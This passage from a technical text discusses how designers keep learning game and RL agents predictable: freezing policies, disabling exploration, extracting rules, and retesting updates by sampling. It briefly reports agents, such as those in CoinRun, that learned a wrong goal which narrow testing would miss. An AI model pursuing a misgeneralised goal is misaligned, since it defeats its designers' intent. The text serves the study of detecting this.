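Freezing an agent's learning prevents it from adjusting when the world changes. Pozanco's learning drone recovered after its requests moved from the volcano to the lake, but a frozen one would have kept preparing for eruptions. Freezing also preserves mistakes. Langosco and colleagues tested agents that had finished training, so the wrong goals those agents had learned in CoinRun stayed fixed. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved and generalized to the right goal,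 even though it received no information about rewards there.

Leaving learning switched on doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies how deep reinforcement learning agents can lose the ability to learn from new data. Such an agent could keep changing unpredictably without getting better at its new task.

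Keeping several frozen policies is a compromise between predictability and adaptability. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) studies agents that store an archive of policies while they work through a repeating series of tasks, to recover old skills quickly. CBRetaliate did something similar with its Q-tables. Designers could test every stored policy before deployment, and an observer would then only have to predict which one the agent would load. But the agent could adapt only to conditions that suit a policy in the archive.

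### Switching off exploration

With ε = 0, LGDA's entropy falls to zero (apart from ties), and the observer no longer has to allow for random choices. But the agent also loses its main way of discovering that another goal has become better. With five goals and ε = 0.1, it tries each of the less valued goals about once in every 50 visits to an entry. Without exploration, it won't try them again until the value of its preferred goal falls below theirs. A designer could instead limit random choices to goals that are harmless in the current situation, which would keep some exploration and prevent the worst surprises.

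Setting ε to 0 removes random actions, but it doesn't make a network's choices stable while it is still learning. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN often trained well without random actions because its constantly changing preferences varied its behaviour enough. When they also had it act with a copy of the network that they updated only occasionally, which removed most of those changes from its behaviour, its performance often collapsed. This is a reason to keep exploration during training, but not after the agent has finished learning.

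### Extracting rules

A designer can also turn learned knowledge into rules that people can read. Rules derived from a table can be exact. Suppose LGDA always switches to HiRangeTeam when its number of archers differs from the expected number. One rule would then replace 2,560 entries, since half of the 1,024 possible patterns have a mismatch in that coordinate and each pattern has an entry for each of the five current goals.

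Rules usually only approximate how a network chooses goals. If they match the network's choice 95% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong prediction in 20 independent discrepancies is still 64%. The mismatches may also occur mostly in unusual situations, where a prediction would be most useful.

The designer can avoid wrong predictions by having the agent follow the rules instead of the network. Its goals are then as predictable as those of a hand-written system, but it loses whatever the network did better in the remaining 5% of cases. It also stops adapting until someone extracts a new set of rules.

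### Retesting after updates

Designers can let an agent keep learning in the background while a fixed copy stays in use. Before replacing that copy, they run the new version on a standard set of situations and review every change of goal. They could compare all 5,115 entries in LGDA, but with a network they have to sample situations. If none of 300 randomly chosen situations produces a different goal, they can be 95% confident that the new version chooses a different goal in at most about 1% of such situations.

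The agent then adapts only as often as its designers release a new version. With weekly releases, it could spend several days pursuing a goal it had already learned to avoid. Testing every update of a network would be impractical. At a change rate of 10%, a single update would alter about 30 of the 300 results. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN kept most of the benefit of its changing preferences when its acting copy stayed fixed for about 1,000 updates. That is 16,000 frames, or less than five minutes of play at 60 frames a second. Even at that pace, the tests would have to be automatic.

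A random sample also provides little information about rare situations. If the convoy meets a distress call in one voyage out of 1,000, a sample of 300 voyages has only a 26% chance of including one. Testers should therefore add situations in which an agent with a plausible wrong goal would behave differently from one with the right goal. Anyone who tested the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have discovered that it had learned the wrong goal.
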